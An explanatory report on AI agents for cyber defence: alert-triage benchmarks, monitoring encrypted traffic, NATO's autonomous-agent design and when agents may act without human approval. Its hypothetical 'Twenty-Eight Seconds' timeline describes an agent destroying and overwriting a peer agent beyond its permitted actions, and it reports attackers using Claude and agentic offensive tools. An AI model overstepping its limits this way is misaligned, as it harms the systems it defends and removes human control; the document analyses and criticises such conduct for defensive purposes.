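All five designs missed at least 40% of the attacks. The simplest, which searched up to three times and then decided, did best, missing 91 of 225. Longer deliberation didn't help. One design wrote questions to check its own decision. It had caught 121 attacks before this check but only 67 afterwards, so it missed 70%.

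One possible reason, based on logs of the agents' searches, is that they often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. An agent that alternated between searching and reasoning dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. In the certificate example, such an agent could have searched for other logins from the mobile network, found none and closed the alert.

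Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that makes closing an alert harder than escalating it. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another challenges the verdict using only the recorded evidence, and a judge decides. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was complete enough to justify closing it. In one case, the investigating agent was 95% confident that seven logins in three minutes were an attack. The challenger objected that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the judge correctly closed the alert.

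AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless alerts. The debate doesn't explain most of this improvement. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all on harmless alerts, so it removed false positives but caught no additional attacks. The agent that gathered the evidence produced the gain in attacks caught. The researchers had adjusted the system's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped.

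The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules, both about rejected requests to a web server, had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false positives. Ordinary visitors to a real website also cause rejected requests, so neither score is a reliable guide to performance elsewhere. In a second recording from the same family of data, where attacks were rarer and more varied, AIDA caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms.

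If AIDA's error rates did carry over to the illustration, it would pass on 9 or 10 of the 10 true alerts a day and about 12 of the 1,000 false ones. Analysts would then have about 22 alerts to read instead of 1,010, and almost half would be real. Running AIDA on all 1,010 alerts would cost about $110 a day, at the measured 11 cents an alert. Running it on all 1,000,000 sessions would cost about $109,000 a day.

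False alarms are another reason to put a detector that needs little compute in front of the language model. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) compared language models with classical statistical models at detecting threats in log data. The two most accurate classical models found less than a quarter of the threats but wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless cases. The language model Qwen3-Next-80B found 96% of the threats but wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless cases. The paper's own combination of three language models found 71% and wrongly flagged 12%. At that rate, the million daily sessions in the illustration would produce about 120,000 false alerts a day.

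### How far to trust the scores

Some published results come from very small tests. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an LLM agent caught every attack in a synthetic test, while a set of fixed rules caught 75%. The test had six alerts, four of them attacks, so the agent caught one more attack than the rules did.

Scoring can also go wrong. Many researchers let a model answer in free text and use a script to pick out its verdict. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) warns that any such script can distort the score, because it may fail to recognise an answer phrased in an unexpected way. Nie and colleagues also found that assessment methods often differ too much for readers to compare the results.

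An organisation therefore has to test an agent on its own network to know how it would perform there, using alerts whose true causes its analysts have established. The test should measure the share of attacks the agent closes and the share of harmless alerts it escalates. Overall accuracy doesn't show either: in the illustration, a program that closed all 1,010 alerts unread would be 99% accurate, even though it would have closed every attack.

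People who work in SOCs also worry most about missed attacks, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners' views. About half of the participants thought the main obstacle was that the SOC couldn't give a model the right data. The researchers caution that the participants were experts in security, not language models, and may have misjudged the causes of some failures. Still, the participants' view fits what Tsegai and colleagues observed. However well an agent reasons, it can't find the ticket for a replaced laptop if the IT department doesn't record replacements.

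### Watching traffic that encryption hides

An agent also needs to see traffic to investigate it. Kott and colleagues' NATO design requires that "all relevant communications traffic shall be observable for the agent." This conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which is meant to keep a monitoring agent, or anyone else besides the sender and receiver, from reading a message. The conflict is mild in a military vehicle, because one owner controls every device and the agent sits on the devices it protects. It is more serious on an office network, which also carries messages from suppliers, customers and staff who have never agreed to let a program read them.

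The least intrusive approach is to analyse metadata, the information about a connection that remains visible when its contents are encrypted. It normally includes the network addresses at both ends, the time, the duration and the amount of data, and often the name of the server. This is enough to show the manager's account logging in from a mobile network at night, or a large transfer to an unfamiliar address, but not that somebody has changed the driver's name in a release order. Metadata analysis leaves the encryption intact, but the records still show who talks to whom and when, so a log of an employee's connections to a clinic or a trade union is sensitive.

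Monitoring at the endpoint means running the agent on the laptop or server itself. The agent can see which program used a private key and, if people allow it, read messages before encryption or after decryption. This is the only one of the three approaches that could have found the exported key. But whoever takes over the agent gains the same access on every device where it runs. An intruder who controls the laptop may also switch the agent off or feed it false records. Kott and colleagues expect enemy malware to look for the agent and try to destroy it. Head office also can't install an agent on a phone that belongs to the driver's employer.

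Decrypting inspection uses a proxy, a server between the organisation and the internet. The organisation sets up its laptops to trust certificates that the proxy issues. When a laptop connects to a website, the proxy presents a certificate in that site's name, decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The agent can then read web traffic from many devices without running on each one.

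In exchange, the office gives up much of what TLS provides. The laptop has to rely on the proxy to check the website's real certificate. The proxy also holds passwords and private messages from the whole office in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. It still can't read a release order encrypted with S/MIME or a message sent through Signal, because both stay encrypted inside the connection it has opened. The manager's certificate login would fail because the proxy doesn't have the private key needed to log in to the mail server.

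For trusted communications, metadata and endpoint records are the better starting point. The agent in the example solved its case without reading any of the manager's mail, using login records, a ticket search, a forwarding rule and a laptop's log of which program had accessed a key. An organisation can collect such records everywhere and leave message contents closed until an analyst has a specific reason to open them. Decrypting traffic to inspect it is easier to justify for ordinary web browsing than for connections that carry signed orders.

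A hosted language model exposes logs to its vendor, just as it does source code. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to restrict the data they expose to AI systems. Doing so may not reduce accuracy much. On a sample of 300 alerts, AIDA scored the same with GPT-4.1 as with Qwen3.5 9B, a freely downloadable model small enough to run on an organisation's own server. Size alone was a poor guide to accuracy, though. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large as Qwen3.5 9B, AIDA missed more than 90% of the attacks.

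## Responding to an intrusion when help may be out of reach

An agent that has found a copied key, two devices online at once and an unfamiliar forwarding rule has good evidence that somebody has broken into the logistics manager's account. It must then stop the intruder without blocking head office's orders to the depot, which is hard because most ways of shutting out an intruder also interrupt legitimate messages. In an office, an analyst can weigh stopping the intruder against keeping messages flowing, but an agent in a vehicle whose radio the enemy is jamming may have to make that decision alone.

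### Six responses and their side effects

Blocking a session ends a single connection, in this case between the thief's device and the mail server. The agent usually adds a firewall rule to stop the device from reconnecting. The block works at once, and an analyst can lift it in seconds. But the thief's address belongs to a mobile phone company, which may share it among many customers, so the rule could also shut out the depot's drivers. The thief still has the key and can return from another address. Closing a whole port, a numbered entry point that a service uses, is even less selective. Kott and colleagues give the example of a port whose closure shuts down a vehicle's internal communication system.

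Rerouting sends messages along a different path, for example over a mobile network when the agent suspects the office router has been compromised. The order still reaches the depot, so this is the mildest of the six responses. But the new path may be slower, carry less traffic or have weaker protection, and an attacker may already be listening on it.

Isolating a device cuts all its connections, which keeps an intruder from moving on to other machines or sending out stolen data. It also stops the device's legitimate work, so if the agent isolates the mail server, head office can't email orders. If the agent leaves no separate connection for administrators, somebody has to go to the machine to repair it.

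Revoking the manager's certificate should stop the depot from accepting the thief's orders, but it also blocks the manager's genuine orders until the manager has a new certificate. If the depot can't reach the certification authority to learn of the revocation, its software may accept the thief's orders or reject everybody's, depending on how administrators set it up. Even after the revocation, a thief who has copied both old encrypted messages and the key that opens them can still read them.

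Diverting the intruder means steering them to a decoy, often called a honeypot, such as an imitation server or a fake password file. The intruder wastes time there while the defenders watch. A mistaken diversion can do more harm than a mistaken block. If a firewall blocks the manager by mistake, the manager sees an error and can phone the depot. If the agent diverts the manager to a fake mail server, the order appears to go out but never reaches the depot.

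Restoring a clean image replaces a device's software with a copy the defenders trust. This can remove malware even when nobody has found every part of it. The device is out of service during the restore, and it may lose anything stored since the copy was made, including unsent orders and the logs that show how the intruder got in. An old image also brings back flaws that administrators have since patched. Restoring the device doesn't stop an intruder from using a key they have already copied.

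To secure the manager's account, head office would need to end the session, delete the forwarding rule, revoke the certificate and phone the depot to tell staff to confirm the manager's orders another way for now. An agent in a vehicle whose communications are jammed can't make that call.

### NATO's design for an agent that may be cut off

Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, divide military systems into two groups. A security operations centre (SOC) can monitor office systems and, in peacetime, command systems, because they stay connected. Communication systems, weapons and command systems in combat need their own agents, because a vehicle may be out of contact and its crew is unlikely to include a security specialist.

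The NATO group's Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) architecture is a plan for such an agent. Four of its five core functions make up the working cycle described earlier: sensing and judging the state of the system, planning, acting and learning. The fifth is collaborating and negotiating with other agents, the command node that directs them, or a person.

All five depend on a stored model of the world, which describes the normal and degraded conditions of the agent, the system it defends and the threats to both. The agent also keeps a history of past states and a set of rules for how one state leads to another, with an estimate of confidence in each. For a vehicle, Kott and colleagues suggest storing network connections, logs, performance measurements, lists of normal behaviour and a description of each nearby machine, which can include the probability that an attacker has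 compromised it.

The agent's model can miss important events. In one of the architecture's examples, malware enters a vehicle's management system during maintenance, spreads to the battle management system and then attacks the communication system. The agent detects an odd connection to the communication system and rates the machines at both ends as more likely to be compromised. When the malware then takes over the communication system, the agent detects nothing and leaves its model unchanged, so it could later call for help through a radio that the enemy controls.

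To plan, the agent uses one function to list the actions available in a given state and another to predict what each action might lead to. It applies them in turn to build a tree of possible futures. With 20 possible actions at each step, the tree contains 3.2 million sequences of five actions, even if every action has only one outcome. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent would probably have to discard many branches without exploring them.

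In another example, an agent finds a changed system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission while its vehicle is in combat. It can do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. The agent predicts that shutting down the radio may cause a weapon to malfunction. It can predict this only if its model includes the link between the two. An agent could discover such links while the vehicle is parked, by closing a port, seeing what stops working and reopening it. But Kott and colleagues consider such experiments inappropriate in most military situations, so the agent would depend largely on what engineers had recorded beforehand.

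The agent normally chooses the plan whose predicted outcome best fits the mission's goals. In an emergency, it takes one of the first plans it finds. It therefore compares the fewest plans in combat, when a bad choice may do the most harm.

Kott and colleagues admit that an action may "break" the friendly computer, a risk that applies to any of these plans. They would allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, under rules of engagement. They accept the remaining risk because the enemy may do worse if the agent does nothing. That argument is weaker in an office, where an analyst can usually be reached and a short delay seldom leads to deaths.

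### A master agent or a group of equals

The architecture can be deployed centrally or peer-to-peer. In a central deployment, a master agent evaluates the data and gives orders to client agents, which can be simple scripts. This makes responses easier to coordinate, but the master is a single point of failure. Some clients can be full copies of the master, ready to take over.

In a peer-to-peer deployment, each agent makes its own judgements and negotiates with the others. An agent that loses contact can still protect its own part of the system, which is a large advantage under jamming, but communication and coordination are more complicated. In Kott and colleagues' example, one agent warns another that a service they both run is malicious. The second agent may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, ask for a favour in return or ignore the warning. If the service carries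 messages between the two devices, one end may shut down while the other keeps sending.

Theron and colleagues also see value in emergent behaviour, which arises when agents cooperate and is hard to predict from their individual rules. They think it could disturb enemy software. It would also make the group harder for its own commanders to predict.

Either kind of agent can ask the command node for a decision, such as whether to delete a suspicious application. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order, and if no reply comes, it decides for itself. An enemy can therefore leave the decision to the agent by jamming the link. Waiting indefinitely would be worse in some attacks, because jamming could then disable the defence. Theron and colleagues mention a fail-safe mode as one way for an agent to avoid harming the system it defends. In a communication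 system, such a mode might keep a few essential channels open and block software changes until somebody answers.

### Twenty-eight seconds without help

Kott and colleagues' report includes a hypothetical timeline, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", from De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott's *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019). Three agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each defend a friendly device, such as an Android phone. Red-35 is enemy malware on Blue-17's device. The times illustrate the order of events and don't come from a test.

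| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 enters the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and predicts a probable compromise |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting for them |
| 12 | Blue-17 isolates the suspected malware in a decoy |
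| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 neutralises Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

Until the twelfth second, Blue-17 behaves sensibly. It asks for help before it acts. Because its detection is uncertain, it doesn't delete the suspected malware but puts it in a decoy, where the agent can watch it. If the program turned out to be harmless, people could probably release it.

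Blue-17 treats its fellow agent much more harshly. When the signature check fails, it concludes that Blue-23 "may be compromised". In the next step, without any new evidence, it has "discovered" that Blue-23 "has been compromised". It then destroys or quarantines Blue-23's software, which also breaks the architecture's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer.

The situation was also less urgent by then, because Blue-17 had already dealt with Red-35 and no longer needed advice. It could have rejected the reply and looked for more evidence while leaving Blue-23 running.

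### What an invalid signature proves

If a message fails its signature check, Blue-17 shouldn't rely on it, but Blue-17 can't tell from the check why it failed. Malware on Blue-23's device may have changed the reply, or jamming may have damaged it on the way. The two agents may have been using different keys after a key change, or somebody else may have sent the message in Blue-23's name.

The strength of the evidence depends on how common each cause is. Suppose that 1% of peers are compromised and that, under jamming, 50% of compromised peers and 2% of healthy ones send replies with invalid signatures. Some compromised peers pass the check because malware that can use a device's private key can produce valid signatures.

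If C stands for a compromised peer and F for a failed check, then

P(C|F) = 0.01 × 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

Among 10,000 peers, 50 of the 100 compromised ones and 198 of the 9,900 healthy ones would fail. An agent that followed Blue-17's example would therefore remove about four healthy peers for every compromised one.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Blue-17 has just found malware on its own device, so it has reason to think the enemy has reached its neighbours too. If 10% of peers are compromised, the probability after a failed check rises to about 74%. An agent needs to estimate this starting probability before it can interpret the signature, and the architecture's world model can already store that estimate.

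A commander might decide that even a 20% chance of an enemy agent inside the network is too high. At that probability, removing Blue-23 is better than doing nothing if leaving a compromised agent in place would do more than about four times as much harm as removing a healthy one. That may be true of a device that controls weapons. But Blue-17 can also ignore Blue-23's advice and stop sending it sensitive information, which prevents much of the harm and is easy to undo.

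### How an enemy could make agents remove one another

An enemy can make a signature check fail without Blue-23's private key, either by altering the reply in transit or by sending a false reply that appears to come from Blue-23. If Blue-17 treats a failed check as proof of compromise, the enemy can get Blue-17 to attack a healthy device.

Suppose enemy interference makes healthy peers fail the check as often as compromised ones, which is half the time in the illustration. A failed check is then no evidence of compromise, so the probability of compromise stays at 1%. Blue-17 would remove 99 healthy peers for every compromised one.

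The damage could spread if Blue-19 saw Blue-17 destroying the software of a healthy peer, which is also what a compromised agent would do. If Blue-19 followed the same rule, it would remove Blue-17. Each removal would leave fewer agents to detect real malware and give the remaining agents more reason to treat one another as compromised.

Replacing a removed agent carries its own risks. The copy has to travel over the link that the enemy is jamming, so Blue-17 might disable Blue-23 and then fail to replace it. The copy also comes from the only device on which anyone has detected malware. De Lucia and colleagues would reduce that danger by running the agent outside the device's operating system, where the malware should be unable to alter it. Even then, an attacker who takes over one agent might be able to use the copying mechanism to install software on the others.

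Blue-17 might also learn the wrong lesson. De Lucia and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for a successful course of action so that it improves. But after overwriting Blue-23, Blue-17 may have no way to find out whether Blue-23 had been healthy, so it could count the removal as a success and act faster next time. De Lucia and colleagues recognise a similar problem with requests for help, and don't want an agent to learn from repeated silence that asking the command node is pointless.

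### Checking a suspect peer

Blue-17 could begin by sending Blue-23 another request, with a new random number that the signed reply must include so that an enemy could not reuse an old message. In the illustration, if a second failure were independent of the first, it would raise the probability of compromise from 20% to about 86%. But if jamming spoiled half of the second replies from healthy peers that had failed once, the probability would stay at 20%. The second request should therefore travel by another route, such as a cable or a different radio, if one is available.

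A better check examines the device itself. Kott and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which a protected chip measures a device's software and another device checks the result. Suppose 80% of compromised peers and 1% of healthy ones fail this check. Of the 248 peers with invalid signatures, about 40 compromised and 2 healthy ones would fail it. The probability that a peer in this group is compromised would be about 95%, which is a much better basis for removal. For the peers that passed, the probability would be about 5%.

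Attestation can miss malware that arrives after a device starts up, because the chips that Kott and colleagues describe measure software only at startup. The architecture's developers call for new methods of checking an agent while it runs. They also propose giving each agent a reputation based on how others have seen it behave. An agent with a long record of accurate warnings would then keep some of its standing after one damaged message. But an attacker could exploit this system by behaving well until the agents trust it.

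Other agents can also contribute evidence. De Lucia and colleagues suggest requiring a certain number of nodes to approve before an agent copies itself to a new device. That rule would have stopped Blue-17 from overwriting Blue-23 on its own. However, a single enemy can create many false agents to outvote the real ones (a Sybil attack). To prevent this, Kott and colleagues want friendly agents to hold keys installed in advance and protected by hardware. Voting also requires communication, and in the scenario Blue-19's answer never arrives.

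When a group can't hold a vote, it is safer to limit what a suspect agent can do to others. Blue-17 should refuse Blue-23's instructions and software, keep secrets from it and record the failed check for the command node. Blue-23 can continue defending its own device. Blue-17 would need a stronger reason to cut Blue-23 off completely, such as seeing it attack another machine.

### What working systems have done

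In 2021 an international working group built AICAproto21, a first prototype of the architecture. According to *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023), it could respond to "an indicated attack with a defensive action". This showed that the parts could work together from warning to response. Because the developers concentrated on building the framework, they tried only a limited range of scenarios. They left automated reasoning for later, so the prototype did not test the judgements that go wrong in the 28-second timeline.

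Blakely and colleagues built their system from open-source components in containers, which are separate packages of software that can run on many kinds of computer. This made the system easy to expand, but running several containers at once could be too much for a drone or another small device. They left open whether a single purpose-built program would save enough computing power to justify the extra work.

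A prototype was then tested at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes six teams that had to complete a list of objectives while preventing other teams from doing the same. Each team's network depended on a simulated power grid. Three teams had the prototype.

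Argonne National Laboratory, which developed that prototype, says the prototype helped the three teams understand the attacks and the attackers. It linked attack patterns, network traffic and target systems in a map of the network and advised its users on what to do next. The exercise therefore tested the prototype as an assistant to human defenders, a much easier role than acting alone on a jammed device. Six teams are also too few to show much, because the three with the prototype would take the top three places one time in 20 even if it made no difference.

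Argonne National Laboratory has since extended this work in a system called Descartes, which takes into account both the attack and the mission of the system it defends. This is the right aim for an agent that protects communications, because a response that stops an intruder can also block an essential message. Argonne lists power grids, autonomous vehicles and undersea vehicles as places where such agents could be useful.

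Language models have made it easier to generate new responses. Frydman and colleagues tested their system, COHORT, in 1,782 attempts on three emulated networks of different sizes, against attacks that included ransomware and data theft. When they added successful defences one at a time, the attacker completed 52% fewer steps by the fourth, and adding more brought no further improvement. Most of COHORT's advantage over a single agent came from dividing the work among specialised agents, and the rest from repeated criticism of each proposed defence.

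COHORT works from a description of an attack that people have already reconstructed, and it can test a defence before anyone installs it. But Blue-17 has to respond to an unfamiliar attack within seconds, and it has no copy of the network to test its plan on.

Frydman and colleagues also compare COHORT with other recent systems. AgentNIRS turns intrusion alerts into firewall rules, but it was evaluated on a dataset. CyberAlly worked in a live cyber range, a network built for exercises, where it suggested responses but did not carry them out. Security products on working networks already respond automatically to known attacks, but they follow prepared scripts called playbooks, so they have the same limits as any scripted agent.

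*When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) reported that the NATO group didn't expect its agents to be ready for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 to 2034. The group made that forecast before language models could plan and use software tools as well as they can now, so it may prove too cautious. But a vehicle without a link can't use a language model in a distant data centre. It would have to carry one on board, and AICAproto21 was already demanding for small devices to run, even without a language model.

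## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

An agent in a vehicle whose communications are jammed acts alone because nobody can answer it. In an office somebody usually can, so the organisation has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take without asking. An intruder can finish before anyone replies to an agent with too little authority, but an agent with too much can cut off the depot after mistaking a replaced laptop for an intrusion.

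### The case for acting without a person

Sometimes the right person is not available. The NATO design assumes that an enemy may cut the link between a vehicle and its experts. An office has a milder version of this problem at two in the morning, when the only analyst on duty may be working on another alert.

AI may stretch these experts further by exposing more organisations to skilled attacks. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues along these lines in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only automated scanning. Because computing power is cheap, attackers can use AI agents to search the forgotten web addresses and old code of organisations that no skilled person would have bothered with. A medicine depot, for example, would then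 need the kind of defence that only a bank needed before.

Governments most often cite speed as the reason to let agents act alone. In July 2026, Britain's NCSC said that work that once took attackers weeks can now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. However, the NCSC was describing reconnaissance and the search for flaws, much of which an attacker can do before entering the victim's network. How long a defender can wait for approval depends on the time between the break-in and the damage.

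There is less evidence about that interval. Help Net Security describes intrusions that go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes using agentic offensive frameworks, which coordinate several AI agents in an attack, but it gives no measurements. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, these frameworks began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's defences. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running them on 8,105 hosts.

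These tools have already done harm. By November 2026, CISA had responded to many incidents involving them at US government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which breached systems or made services unavailable (Folha de Pernambuco, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, 2026). The attackers exploited no new flaws, but they had become faster and more persistent, at low cost.

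The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, has studied what such agents can do under controlled conditions. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* reports that AI agents are progressing rapidly on realistic attack scenarios. A simulation can show that an agent is able to complete an attack, but it is weaker evidence of how much time a real defender would have.

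In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to do most of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so even these attackers accepted some delay to keep control.

TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece, concludes that defenders must respond with equally agentic defences. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) rejects this reasoning because attacks already spread at machine speed without AI. The ransomware WannaCry spread from network to network by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because its kill switch had been activated.

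A fast attack doesn't necessarily require an AI defender. WannaCry spread quickly, but it depended on one flaw in one file-sharing protocol, so administrators could stop it by patching the flaw or closing the port. An attacking AI agent can try another route when one is closed, which is a better reason to use a defence that can also adapt. However, techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak passwords and other credentials, or people's trust. The NCSC expects agentic defence to become the best answer to these attacks in time, but tells organisations to put basic security first while the technology matures.

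### Why defenders have more to lose

An attacker whose tool crashes a mail server loses one target, but when a defender's agent crashes it, head office can't send orders and someone has to account for the failure. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from this difference in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems".

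An attacker mainly needs to know whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection, but a defender also needs the agreement of the people who run, use and answer for the systems. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports Chismon's conclusion that AI-enabled attacks will grow, while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up unless defenders approach the problem differently. Copying the attackers' methods would risk breaking things.

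Some companies that sell security products urge caution about automation, even though they have reason to favour it. Rik Ferguson of Forescout wants defences that can help contain an attack as quickly as AI-enabled attackers operate, but he warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in medical, industrial and public-sector systems can be as disruptive as the attack. An agent that isolates an infected hospital server may also cut off the patient records on it.

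An agent's speed makes such mistakes harder to contain. The Five Eyes agencies (from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent that wrongly blocks one session a second will have blocked 900 by the time an analyst checks its log 15 minutes later.

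Agents may also do things that nobody intended. In August 2026, after several incidents of this kind, the NCSC issued interim advice to confine agents to sandboxes, control their access tightly and keep them under human oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A defence agent can't work entirely inside a sandbox because it has to change live systems, so the organisation has to rely more on limiting what the agent may do to those systems.

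### How sure the agent should be before it acts

Both arguments depend on comparing harms. Suppose the agent must either act now or do nothing, and let p be the probability that the attack is real. D is the harm caused by acting on a false alarm. L is the harm that acting prevents in a real attack, minus any disruption the action causes.

If the agent acts, it risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. If it does nothing, it risks an expected loss of p × L. Acting is better when

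p × L > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (D + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, or how sure the agent has to be. It depends only on the ratio of D to L, so an organisation can measure both in any unit, such as pounds or hours of lost work.

In an example with invented values, blocking a legitimate user's session does 1 unit of harm, because the user has to log in again, and blocking a thief's session prevents 100 units. Blocking is therefore worthwhile on average when the probability that the session belongs to a thief is above 1/101, or about 1%.

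The second action is revoking the issuing certificate, which the certification authority uses to sign everyone else's certificates. The depot should then reject every order signed with a certificate from that authority until staff have new certificates. Suppose a mistaken revocation loses 5,000 units, and a correct one saves 10,000 because a thief with the issuing key could impersonate anybody. The threshold is 5,000/15,000, or about 33%.

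Both thresholds are lower than most people would expect. Because attacks are rare, only about 1% of the raw alerts in the earlier illustration were genuine. An agent that blocked the session behind every alert would block about 1,000 harmless sessions a day, losing 1,000 units, and stop about 10 attacks, saving about 1,000 units. The organisation would break even, but the people whose harmless sessions the agent blocked might still object.

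The other threshold would let an agent revoke the certificate even if it thought there was only a 40% chance that somebody had stolen the issuing key. That may be the right choice if there is no time to ask anyone, because failing to revoke after a theft would cause twice the loss of revoking needlessly. Usually there is time for a person to check.

### When it is worth asking first

Asking a person has a benefit only if the alarm is false and the person notices. If c is the share of false alarms that the person catches, asking saves (1 − p) × c × D on average. It has a cost only if the attack is real, because the damage continues while the agent waits. If the attack causes a loss of h per minute and the person takes t minutes to answer, the expected cost of waiting is p × h × t. When the evidence is already strong enough to justify acting, the agent should ask first if

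(1 − p) × c × D > p × h × t

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of an attack that does 10 units of damage a minute. The analyst catches 80% of false alarms and takes 15 minutes to answer. The expected damage from waiting is 0.9 × 10 × 15, or 135 units.

For the issuing certificate, with D at 5,000, asking the analyst first saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 5,000, or 400 units, so the agent should ask. For the logistics manager's own certificate, where a mistaken revocation might do 100 units of harm, asking saves only 8. The agent should revoke that certificate at once and tell the analyst afterwards.

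The answer depends on the delay. Roth observes that deciding to take a working system offline can take an hour, even if the alert arrives in seconds. The table shows the same example with an hour's delay.

| Action | Delay in minutes | Saved by asking | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the manager's certificate | 15 | 8 | 135 | Act |
| Revoke the issuing certificate | 15 | 400 | 135 | Ask |
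| Revoke the issuing certificate | 60 | 400 | 540 | Act |
| Revoke the issuing certificate, after first blocking the suspect's connection | 60 | 400 | 108 | Ask |

With these values, asking about the issuing certificate is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about 44 minutes. An organisation that wants people to keep control of its most disruptive actions therefore needs somebody on call who can decide quickly. Otherwise it must choose between an agent that acts alone and one that waits too long.

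In the last row, the agent blocks the suspect's connection before asking for approval. If this reduces the loss from 10 units a minute to 2, the agent can wait an hour for a decision about the certificate. Many intrusions should allow this combination of a small step now and a large one after approval, but it fails if the thief has already copied the issuing key and can use it from anywhere.

Asking an analyst can also make sense when the evidence is too weak for the agent to act alone. Suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that the issuing key was stolen, which is below the 33% threshold. If the analyst approves every justified revocation, asking has an expected benefit of 0.2 × (10,000 − 150), or 1,970 units. The analyst will also approve a fifth of the false alarms, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 × 5,000, or 800 units. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing if the analyst's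 time costs less than the difference of 1,170 units.

### What the two rules leave out

The second rule assumes that the analyst never refuses to stop a real attack, but some analysts will, particularly if the agent explains its evidence badly. A wrong refusal loses the whole 10,000 units instead of 15 minutes' worth. If the analyst wrongly refused 5% of real attacks, this would add an average of 443 units to the loss from asking about the issuing certificate, for a total of 578. Asking would then be worse than acting at once, because it saves only 400. Asking becomes the worse choice at a refusal rate of about 3%, so how well people judge these requests matters as much as how fast they answer.

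The rules also depend on the agent's probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts it rates as 90% likely to be attacks are real attacks. Language models can be overconfident, as when an agent mistook the seven harmless logins for an attack.

Errors of this kind do a lot of harm when D is large. Suppose an agent puts the chance that somebody has stolen the issuing key at 40%, but such suspicions turn out to be right only 10% of the time. Under the first rule it will revoke the certificate, which on average will cause 4,500 units of damage and avert 1,000 units of loss. An organisation would have to compare many of the agent's estimates with what really happened to check its calibration. Organisations see many suspicious sessions, but few see enough thefts of issuing keys to make that comparison.

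Assuming a fixed loss per minute is also a simplification. A thief who needs five minutes to copy a customer database does all the damage in those five minutes. An answer after fifteen minutes is as useless as one after an hour, so the agent must act at once or accept the loss. In other attacks, nothing happens for days, and the agent can wait without much risk.

Finally, the rules treat each decision separately, but an agent's mistakes often come in groups. If 10,000 laptops install the same software update and the agent mistakes it for malware, it may isolate all of them, even though each decision could look reasonable by itself. A simple protection is to limit how many devices the agent can isolate in an hour without asking.

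These formulas help an organisation find out which quantities matter for a particular action. It shouldn't put invented numbers into them and let the agent act on the result. If every plausible value leads to the same choice, as with blocking one session on strong evidence, an exact estimate is unnecessary. A person should decide if the choice changes when the delay doubles or the agent is slightly overconfident.

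### The NCSC's framework for rating actions

In September 2026 Chismon proposed starting from the action instead of the alert. Organisations can use the NCSC's framework to estimate how risky each defensive action is, then automate the lowest-risk ones. ITPro notes that these are often tasks in which the agent advises a person and doesn't touch a system directly.

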